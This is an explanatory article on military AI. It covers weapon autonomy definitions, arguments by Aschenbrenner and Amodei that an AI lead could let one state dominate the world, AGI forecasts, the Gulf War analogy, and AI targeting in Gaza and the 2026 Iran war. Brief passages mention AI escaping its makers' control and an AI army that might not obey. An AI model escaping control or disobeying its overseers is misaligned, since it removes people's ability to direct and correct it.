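# Military AI and the argument that an army of machines could conquer the world

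## Military AI, deterrence and strategic advantage: the basic ideas

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite pictures to steering a drone onto its target. Some of it is decades old. As AI improved quickly in recent years, several AI developers and strategists began to argue that a state far enough ahead in AI could field forces no other state could resist, and so dominate or even conquer the rest of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have both argued versions of this. They have in mind an army of machines in which AI does most of the sensing, deciding, moving and firing.

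A popular form of the idea is older than their arguments. In September 2017, in a "science lesson" that opened the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin told students that AI was the future of all humankind. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere," he added, "will become the ruler of the world." According to the Texas National Security Review's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the remark moved AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics. Some newspapers took it as a plan for Russia to seize the world with AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, attributed that reading to excitability. Putin had also warned against any one country winning a monopoly and had offered to share Russian know-how, as Fox Business reported in *Russia's Putin*.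 Still, his remark goes directly from leading in a technology to ruling the world, and nearly all of the dispute is about the steps in between.

### What military AI does

People who argue about "AI in war" are often talking about different machines. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recommends avoiding the term as far as possible in military debates, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Avoiding the term may be impractical, but it is useful to sort systems by the job they do, as the paper does.

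A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or plans, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. Engineers wrote the rules for the early ones by hand, while newer ones learn from data. The American company Palantir sells one called MetaConstellation. It takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, picks out vehicles and buildings, and alerts an operator when something matches a rule the operator has set. Much of the public information about it comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing.

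Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Officers often divide combat decisions into four steps, following the American colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. Decision support speeds up only the first three, while an autonomous weapon carries out all four by itself.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so no person has to steer each one. Anduril, an American arms maker, advertises teams of cheap drones under a single human operator. Swarming and autonomous attack are different things, though people often treat them as one. A hundred drones can divide a search area among themselves and still wait for a person to approve every shot.

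Military AI also includes tools for cyber operations, logistics and weapons research. Cyber tools find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, or help defenders repair their own. Logistics software plans supply routes and predicts which parts will break, which strongly affects how long an army can keep fighting. AI for weapons research helps scientists and engineers design better weapons, and it could matter more than all the other uses if it produced a weapon that rivals couldn't counter. Critics doubt that this would happen quickly. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale summarizes their argument that a "wonderweapon" would need energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence.

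These kinds overlap in practice, and a system's role alone does not determine how much it may do without human permission. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed public support for military AI in nine countries, therefore classified six uses by whether they were lethal and by how autonomous they were. The levels of autonomy ranged from systems that give advice, to systems that leave the decision to a human operator, to systems that act alone.

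### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

The differences in control are clearest in drones. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, mainly by remote control over a satellite link and decides when to fire its missiles. If an enemy jams that link, the crew can no longer direct an attack.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with partly autonomous quadcopters. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal, recognise and rank targets with its own camera software, and detonate on impact.

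The same article's example of full autonomy is the V2U, a Russian drone that crashes into its target. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia began using it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Such reports call for caution because an outsider who examines a wreck may learn what its software could do, but can much less easily establish what its owners allowed it to do on a given day.

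The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense (2023), in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it can attack without the operator. The Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but "any tank of this model" is not, so a drone sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

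The definition depends on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service observes, so a weapon can be autonomous with hardly any AI in it. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. So do landmines, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although the Department exempts mines and autonomous cyber tools from the rules that go with its definition. In 2026, a group of experts that meets under a United Nations arms convention agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that adds a requirement that the attack be able to cause loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is also too broad, since a system built to shoot down missiles can kill people when the debris lands on a town.

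A machine that can act alone is not always allowed to. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. That restraint is partly a choice, and a government under pressure could drop it faster than it could build a new drone. American policy would not forbid the change outright. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

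Even those rules may loosen, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid revision could put American troops and allies at risk, particularly if it cut back testing.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

None of the systems described so far would let its owner rule the world. People who expect AI to make that possible usually mean far more capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some writers define superintelligence more strictly. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal uses the word for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields.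 He expects that such a system would transform the entire strategic landscape, but adds that its arrival is not certain.

A state with AGI would have something like an unlimited supply of competent analysts, engineers and drone pilots, but it would still have to build the drones. Superintelligence might also invent things that no human team would have. Neither is itself a weapon, and how much military power either would yield, and how soon, depends on factories and laboratories as much as on software.

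The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this endpoint its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Even the strongest army in the world does not meet this standard if its rivals can still refuse its orders. The standard is also relative, because it depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. Two states that reach superintelligence in the same month may both become enormously powerful without either gaining a decisive advantage over the other. A lead shrinks through diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals by copying, trade, theft or independent invention.

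Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. Pimpale combines them, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder could stop all others from developing stronger technology, could go on developing its own, and might plausibly choose to do so. On this view, a plague that would kill nearly everyone gives a democracy no decisive advantage, because no democracy would release it. It is sensible to consider political will, but including it in the definition has a drawback. Governments change, so a rival that has to plan for the next twenty years will look at what the leader could do, not just at what its current government would do.

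The early Cold War shows the gap between the two. For some years from the late 1940s, only the United States had a practical atomic arsenal and the means to deliver it. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, meaning a war started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. The Soviet Union then acquired its own bombers and long-range missiles, which ended any opportunity that may have existed.

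### Deterrence between two states

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its gain. Suppose two states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons. A would like to be rid of B, but considers losing even one of its own large cities a hundred times worse than anything it would gain. If the chance that B would retaliate and destroy a city is above one in a hundred, A's expected loss exceeds its gain, which is enough to deter it.

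A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war. If country A strikes first, country B's retaliation with its surviving weapons is a second strike. B has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after the most damaging attack A could make. A therefore has little reason to begin by bombing B's cities, because B could then retaliate with its intact missiles. A would instead try a counterforce strike, which is meant to destroy B's weapons before B can use them.

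Such a strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose that B has 100 missiles, spread among silos, trucks and submarines, and that A has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that A destroys them all is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. That chance rises to 37 percent if A's odds per missile improve to 99 percent, and to about 90 percent if they improve to 99.9 percent. Even then, there is a one-in-ten chance that at least one missile survives. If B would fire it and it would get through, that is ten times the risk at which the attack stopped being worthwhile, given the value A places on its own cities.

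The weak point of the arithmetic is its assumption that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. A single attack that disabled them all, for instance by cutting the network that carries B's launch orders, would make the number of missiles irrelevant. Pimpale lists other ways in which deterrence could fail. B's leaders might be dead or unwilling to give the order. A might have missile defences or shelters good enough to make retaliation bearable, or a ruler who did not care how many citizens died. Some strategists expect AI to expose submarines and mobile missiles that are now hard to find, which would make it easier to destroy them individually.

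A vulnerable arsenal also endangers its owner's enemy. If B believes that A could destroy B's missiles, B has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before it loses them. A may then be less safe with a good counterforce weapon than without one, unless the weapon can destroy all of B's missiles and B has no warning of it.

### Winning, coercing, conquering and dominating

People discussing AI and world power often confuse outcomes that differ greatly in difficulty, such as winning a battle and winning a war. If A's drones sink B's fleet, A has won a battle, but B may be able to keep fighting. Putin confused the two in his 2017 talk, when he predicted that future wars would be fought by drones and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have no choice but to surrender. A state that has lost its drones may still have infantry, allies, a large territory and nuclear weapons. Russia,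 for example, kept fighting after Ukraine's strikingly successful drone attack, Operation Spiderweb.

Coercion means making a state do what it would otherwise refuse to do, while its government stays in place. A might use its victory at sea to make B give up an island. To do this, A needs a threat that B believes and a demand that B would rather accept than resist. Small demands are easier to impose than large ones. A may not have to fight if B can see what A's weapons would do. A weapon that works only while it stays secret is a poor tool for coercion, because A cannot reveal it.

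To conquer B, A must take its territory, remove or subdue its government, and make its people obey afterwards. Deterrence is strongest against conquest because B's leaders, who might hesitate to start a nuclear war over an island, have much less to lose once A's forces are closing on the capital. A must also govern B after the fighting ends, and machines that can sink a fleet may be of little use for collecting taxes or running a city.

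The outcome in Bostrom's definition is world domination, which means A must be able to impose its will on every other state, including any that ally against it or might later catch up. A could conquer B and be no closer to this if the conquest frightened all the other states into an alliance.

A country could also dominate without conquering anyone. Forethought describes a country that leads in AI and outgrows the rest until it produces more than 99 percent of the world's output, without having attacked anybody or broken an international norm. The essay is openly speculative, and it tentatively concludes that a leader could probably do this only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Nuclear deterrence would be poorly suited to preventing such a rise. A country may well believe that a rival would destroy its cities in response to an invasion, but it would find it much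 harder to believe that the rival would do so because its economy had doubled again.

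## The argument that an AI army could conquer the world

People who think AI could let one state dominate the rest rarely set out their reasoning step by step. Set out that way, the argument has six premises, any of which could be false.

1. AGI arrives soon, and superintelligence follows. A long stall in AI's ability to do AI research would break this premise.
2. One state, or one close alliance, gets there clearly ahead of the others. The premise fails if two rivals arrive within weeks of each other, or if spies carry the leader's best models abroad.
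3. The leader turns its AI into better weapons, and far more of them. This would be wrong if new weapons still had to wait years for physical tests, or if factories could grow only a little faster than they do today.
4. Rivals cannot catch up before the leader acts. They could if copying a new weapon took less time than building it in large numbers.
5. Nuclear weapons do not stop the leader. A few missiles that stay hidden, and whose crews can still receive orders, might be enough to refute this.
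6. The leader can use its advantage to rule other countries, and chooses to. This fails if machines cannot hold and govern territory, if the leader's own citizens or officials refuse, or if the AI does not obey.

The argument depends least on the word "soon". A state that reached AGI first in 2050 might dominate just as well as one that reached it first in 2027, but an early date would leave other governments less time to prepare.

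The argument requires all its premises to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all are true is about 26 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total is less than 2 percent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think conquest unlikely. But even a one-in-four chance of world conquest would be alarming, so advocates don't need to be sure of every step to call for preparations.

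*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion in a way that shows where people reject this argument. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they accept more or less every premise. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" agree that AI will become that powerful, but they expect humans to lose control of it, in which case no state would conquer the world. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state weapons that beat everyone else's, so they reject premise 3. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these views. For example, they repeatedly cite Amodei for the dominance doctrine, but he has also warned at length that AI could escape its makers' control.

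The dominance doctrine usually includes a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Its believers conclude that a small lead would keep growing until nobody could close it. But the leader's advantage in ability can grow while the rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose AI doubles in ability every three months in two rival states, and one state is six months ahead. Its AI is always four times as capable. If research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the leader's AI becomes 64 times as capable, but the rival still reaches each level six months later. Once progress levels off, the rival catches up within six months, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop the rival.

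### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei claim

Aschenbrenner made the argument in one of its fullest forms in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing weapons day and night. They would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage requires no "godlike" inventions.

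His own account leaves premise 2 far from settled, because he does not assume that the United States would lead. He wrote that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so it might build bigger computing centres. He also wrote that China could easily steal American algorithms unless the laboratories tightened their security.

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he wrote that if one country's military had this and no other country had an equivalent, the conflict would be like a war between humans and mice. In his view, millions or billions of armed drones, flown by AI and coordinated by even more powerful AI, could be an "unbeatable army" and could also suppress dissent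 at home. He was less confident than Aschenbrenner that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and wrote only that he could not be sure deterrence would hold.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that out of 100 million AI geniuses, he would assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. He wrote that a nation three years behind its opponent in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

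Taken literally, these comparisons imply very different rates of progress. A century in a decade is ten years of ordinary progress per calendar year. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth about a decade of technology, and it would take a lead of two to three years to match the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner thinks separated the two sides in the Gulf War. Roughly five centuries separate the last medieval swordsmen from the Marines of 1945, so for a three-year lead to be worth that much, AI would have to speed up military progress more than 150-fold. Amodei presumably meant this comparison as an illustration, not an estimate.

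The comparison with mice, which stands for a gap in intelligence, is harder to quantify. Humans beat mice whenever they meet in the open, but have lived with them for thousands of years without getting rid of them. Amadori and colleagues also quote a comparison from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence could overpower others as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. The conquistadors had steel, horses and guns, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies and were helped by a smallpox epidemic.

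Both men have money at stake. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI at about the time he published his essay, and such a firm does well if investors share his expectations. Amodei runs a company that sells AI. He has defended supplying it to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the export controls on chips that he recommends would hold back his Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to check both men's claims, though they don't make the claims false. Some of Amodei's proposals, including a government power to block the release of dangerous models, would also bind his own company.

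### When such AI might arrive

Some of the earliest dates in current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

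Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

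Lifland and colleagues then estimated a date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth doing, gives July or September 2027. Extending people's own reports of how much AI adds to their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group also warns that it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusion.

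Progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than the group had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that nearly all the forecasters it tracks who changed their dates during 2025 made them later, while all who changed them in early 2026 made them earlier.

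A larger and more varied group expects AGI much later. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047. Part of the difference from the shorter forecasts comes from how AGI is defined. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

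The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate, and people who predicted earlier dates have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Opinion has moved again since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, notes that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

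A government can therefore reasonably plan for premise 1 coming true within a few years, without treating it as certain. But these milestones mostly measure mental work, and the panel's definition excludes physical occupations.

### Four routes to dominance

The routes from a lead in AI to dominance have different requirements and take different amounts of time, though Aschenbrenner and Amodei tend to list future weapons together.

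A cyberattack could come first, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking that shuts down the armed forces of any country without superintelligence. The effect might not last, since the victim would start repairing its networks at once, so the attacker would need another force ready to exploit the confusion.

Drone swarms need the least invention, because simple versions of the machines already exist. Amodei expects AI research to make one country's drones far better than the rest, quicker to manufacture and harder to jam. But the drones would have to be produced on an enormous scale. His 10 million AI geniuses assigned to drone manufacture could redesign every step, but they would still have to obtain motors, batteries and explosives, and a rival might notice a build-up of that size.

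A lead in weapons research is the hardest route to assess. Aschenbrenner writes about weapons of mass destruction thousands of times more destructive than today's, impenetrable missile defences, and ways of disabling nuclear weapons remotely. These are guesses about what science will allow, and he presents some of them as such.

The slowest route is economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks growth rates in the tens of percent a year are plausible once robots do all the physical work. He expects the leader's economy to be far larger than the others within a decade. The leader might have to keep rivals from copying the robots for that whole decade, which is a long time.

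The length of the lead determines which routes to conquest are possible. Aschenbrenner suggests that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In that case he relies on hacking, limited swarms that threaten enemy leaders and their families, and biological weapons. His billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile belong to a longer scenario, in which the leader has had time to build robot factories. An advocate who claims both the speed of a cyberattack and the scale of an industrial build-up has to explain how the leader would achieve both in the same six months.

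### The Gulf War as a test

Aschenbrenner also uses the Gulf War as an example. By his account, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights, all of which Iraq could understand.

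The American defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. He counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops, less than a tenth of the rate Israel suffered in its 1967 victory. Every forecast of losses published before the war was too high, most by more than a factor of ten. But he thinks technology is only half of the explanation.

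The worse-equipped parts of the coalition did not suffer more than the rest, as they should have if better equipment had been enough. The U.S. Marines mostly drove tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights and advanced armour of the Army's M1A1s, but lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the California desert, Army units with M1A1s nearly always lost to a well-trained force playing an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had.

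Biddle argues that the Iraqis lacked basic skill. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its vehicles, which did not stop shells and showed the attackers where to aim from thousands of metres away. Its forward observers failed to warn the main force that American tanks were coming, although a one-word radio message would have been enough. After weeks of air attack, many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and run for the shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

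Biddle tested the point with a computer simulation that reconstructed the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The analysts reran the battle in the simulation with some conditions changed.

| Conditions in the simulated battle | U.S. vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened: full U.S. technology, Iraqis badly dug in and unwarned | 2 |
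| Iraqis well dug in but unwarned | 5 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| No U.S. thermal sights, Iraqis warned but badly dug in | 39 |
| No U.S. thermal sights, Iraqis badly dug in and unwarned | 16 |
| No U.S. thermal sights or air supremacy, Iraqis badly dug in and unwarned | 40 |
| Full U.S. technology, but the Americans attack strung out; Iraqis badly dug in and unwarned | more than 25 |

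Correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors hardly helped the Iraqis. When both were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, even with all their technology, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons make mistakes more damaging, so they make a skilled army devastating against an unskilled one but change much less between two skilled armies.

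This is a simulation of one battle in a desert, and other analysts drew different lessons from the war. Daryl Press argued that the coalition's skill and its technology would each have been enough without the other. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had changed the question. Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, while Biddle wanted to know why the coalition's losses were lower than those of any earlier mechanised attacker. Press's question is more useful for the argument about conquest, because a conqueror needs only to win with losses it can bear. Biddle's work does not show that Iraq would have won with better trenches. But Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also held that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory, so his work gives little support to anyone who credits smart bombs and stealth.

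AI could supply both sides with skill as well as weapons. The leader's commanders would make fewer mistakes and find more of the enemy's. Yet the Iraqi errors were elementary, and a rival whose AI was three years out of date could probably still use it to avoid errors of that kind. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if the leader's weapons are so new that nobody yet knows how to defend against them competently. His case then depends on the lead producing weapons that surprise the rival, and the better sights and bombs of 1991 are no longer a good guide to what such a lead could do.

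Even at face value, the analogy supports only premise 3, that a technological lead wins battles. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The coalition also outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, according to Biddle, and had bombed them for about six weeks before the ground war began. It stopped after driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and did not try to conquer Iraq, which Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years.

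## AI that finds targets, advises commanders and attacks networks

In the first 24 hours of the 1991 air campaign, the American-led coalition struck just over 150 targets in Iraq. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* gives both figures. In 2026 the Americans used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that finds targets and proposes weapons to hit them. A state that could find and hit everything that mattered to an enemy's forces within a day or two might disarm that enemy before it could respond.

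### One target's path through Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, initially to sort drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system now has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

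Suppose an Iranian crew drives a missile launcher out of a tunnel. A satellite photographs it, and perhaps a radar or a listening post also detects it. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Stored information is also added at this stage, including records of what each building is for, and some of it may be years out of date.

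Image-recognition software then draws a yellow box around the launcher on an operator's screen. This saves analysts a lot of work. One satellite company estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its pictures. But the software makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts identified 84 percent of objects correctly, while Maven identified about 60 percent, and fewer than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since its early exercises but gives no newer accuracy figure.

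Maven puts the detection on a map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Analysts once had to combine these by hand, sometimes from printouts. Combining sources can expose an error. For example, a wooden dummy may look like a launcher but sends no radio messages. Combining sources doesn't help if they rely on the same outdated record.

The software next ranks the targets and matches them with weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance. For each target, Maven also compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or missile units that could hit it. A bad ranking is harder to spot than a bad label because a target's importance can't be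 checked against a photograph.

An officer then approves or rejects the strike. According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says a human always makes the final decision. But an officer who sees only what the earlier steps produced has little chance of catching a mistake in the underlying data. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House fears approval could become a formality.

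After the strike, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Errors enter at this stage too, because a drone's camera can show that a tunnel entrance has collapsed but not whether the launcher was inside.

The best evidence of how much work Maven saves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. With about 20 people, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the most efficient American targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. An anonymous American intelligence official has also said that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. Even that combined fifty-fold gain would not shorten the flight to the target. If finding and approving a target takes ten hours and reaching it takes two, speeding up the first part fifty-fold cuts the total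 from twelve hours to a little over two, which makes the whole process between five and six times faster. Any further gain has to come mostly from reaching the target sooner.

American allies now have a version of the system. NATO's Maven reached full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026, and was cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, according to NATO (2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. Exercises can test whether staff officers work faster with the system, but not how well it works when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

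Maven also depends on a few private suppliers. In early 2026, Claude was the only advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its developer, Anthropic, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and told its contractors to remove Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily replace it with other models. A state that leads the world in AI may therefore still have trouble getting the best AI into its own armed forces.

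### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has used an AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the system produced 100 in a day.

In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time in a sample that was checked, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing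 intelligence.

John Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, sees the tens of thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza as evidence that people who can overrule such systems tend to defer to them (*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*). The 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent checking each target are better evidence for this than the death toll, which also depended on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept per target. Whoever sets that limit, it matters far more when software finds targets a hundred times faster.

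### How fast the United States struck Iran

The American military published running totals of the targets it struck in Iran. The table uses U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), its fact sheet for the first 29 days (2026), and the final count in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). The totals are rounded, so the daily averages are approximate.

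| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but other comparisons show smaller increases. The first day was about seven times the 1991 figure, and Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The United States carried out the 2003 assault without Maven but with far more people choosing targets. AI's clearest contribution may therefore be letting a small staff do what once took thousands of people.

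Much of the first day's speed probably came from earlier preparation. The Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a bank of targets, according to the news site Hvylya. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Fast software matters most for those 4,000 because a launcher, unlike a factory, may be gone in an hour.

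The pace then fell by more than three-quarters, although nothing suggests that the software slowed down. Aircraft, crews and munitions are limited, and planners usually hit the most valuable targets first. By August, Just Security was reporting concern about shrinking American stocks of munitions and interceptors. A country would need much larger factories as well as better AI to keep up the first day's pace.

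### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Klare puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them children, and other counts range from 150 to nearly 200. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before. Investigators found that the military had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported that three sources had told CNN the military ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Frankel (2026) wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren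 four months ago* that the full story was still not public by July.

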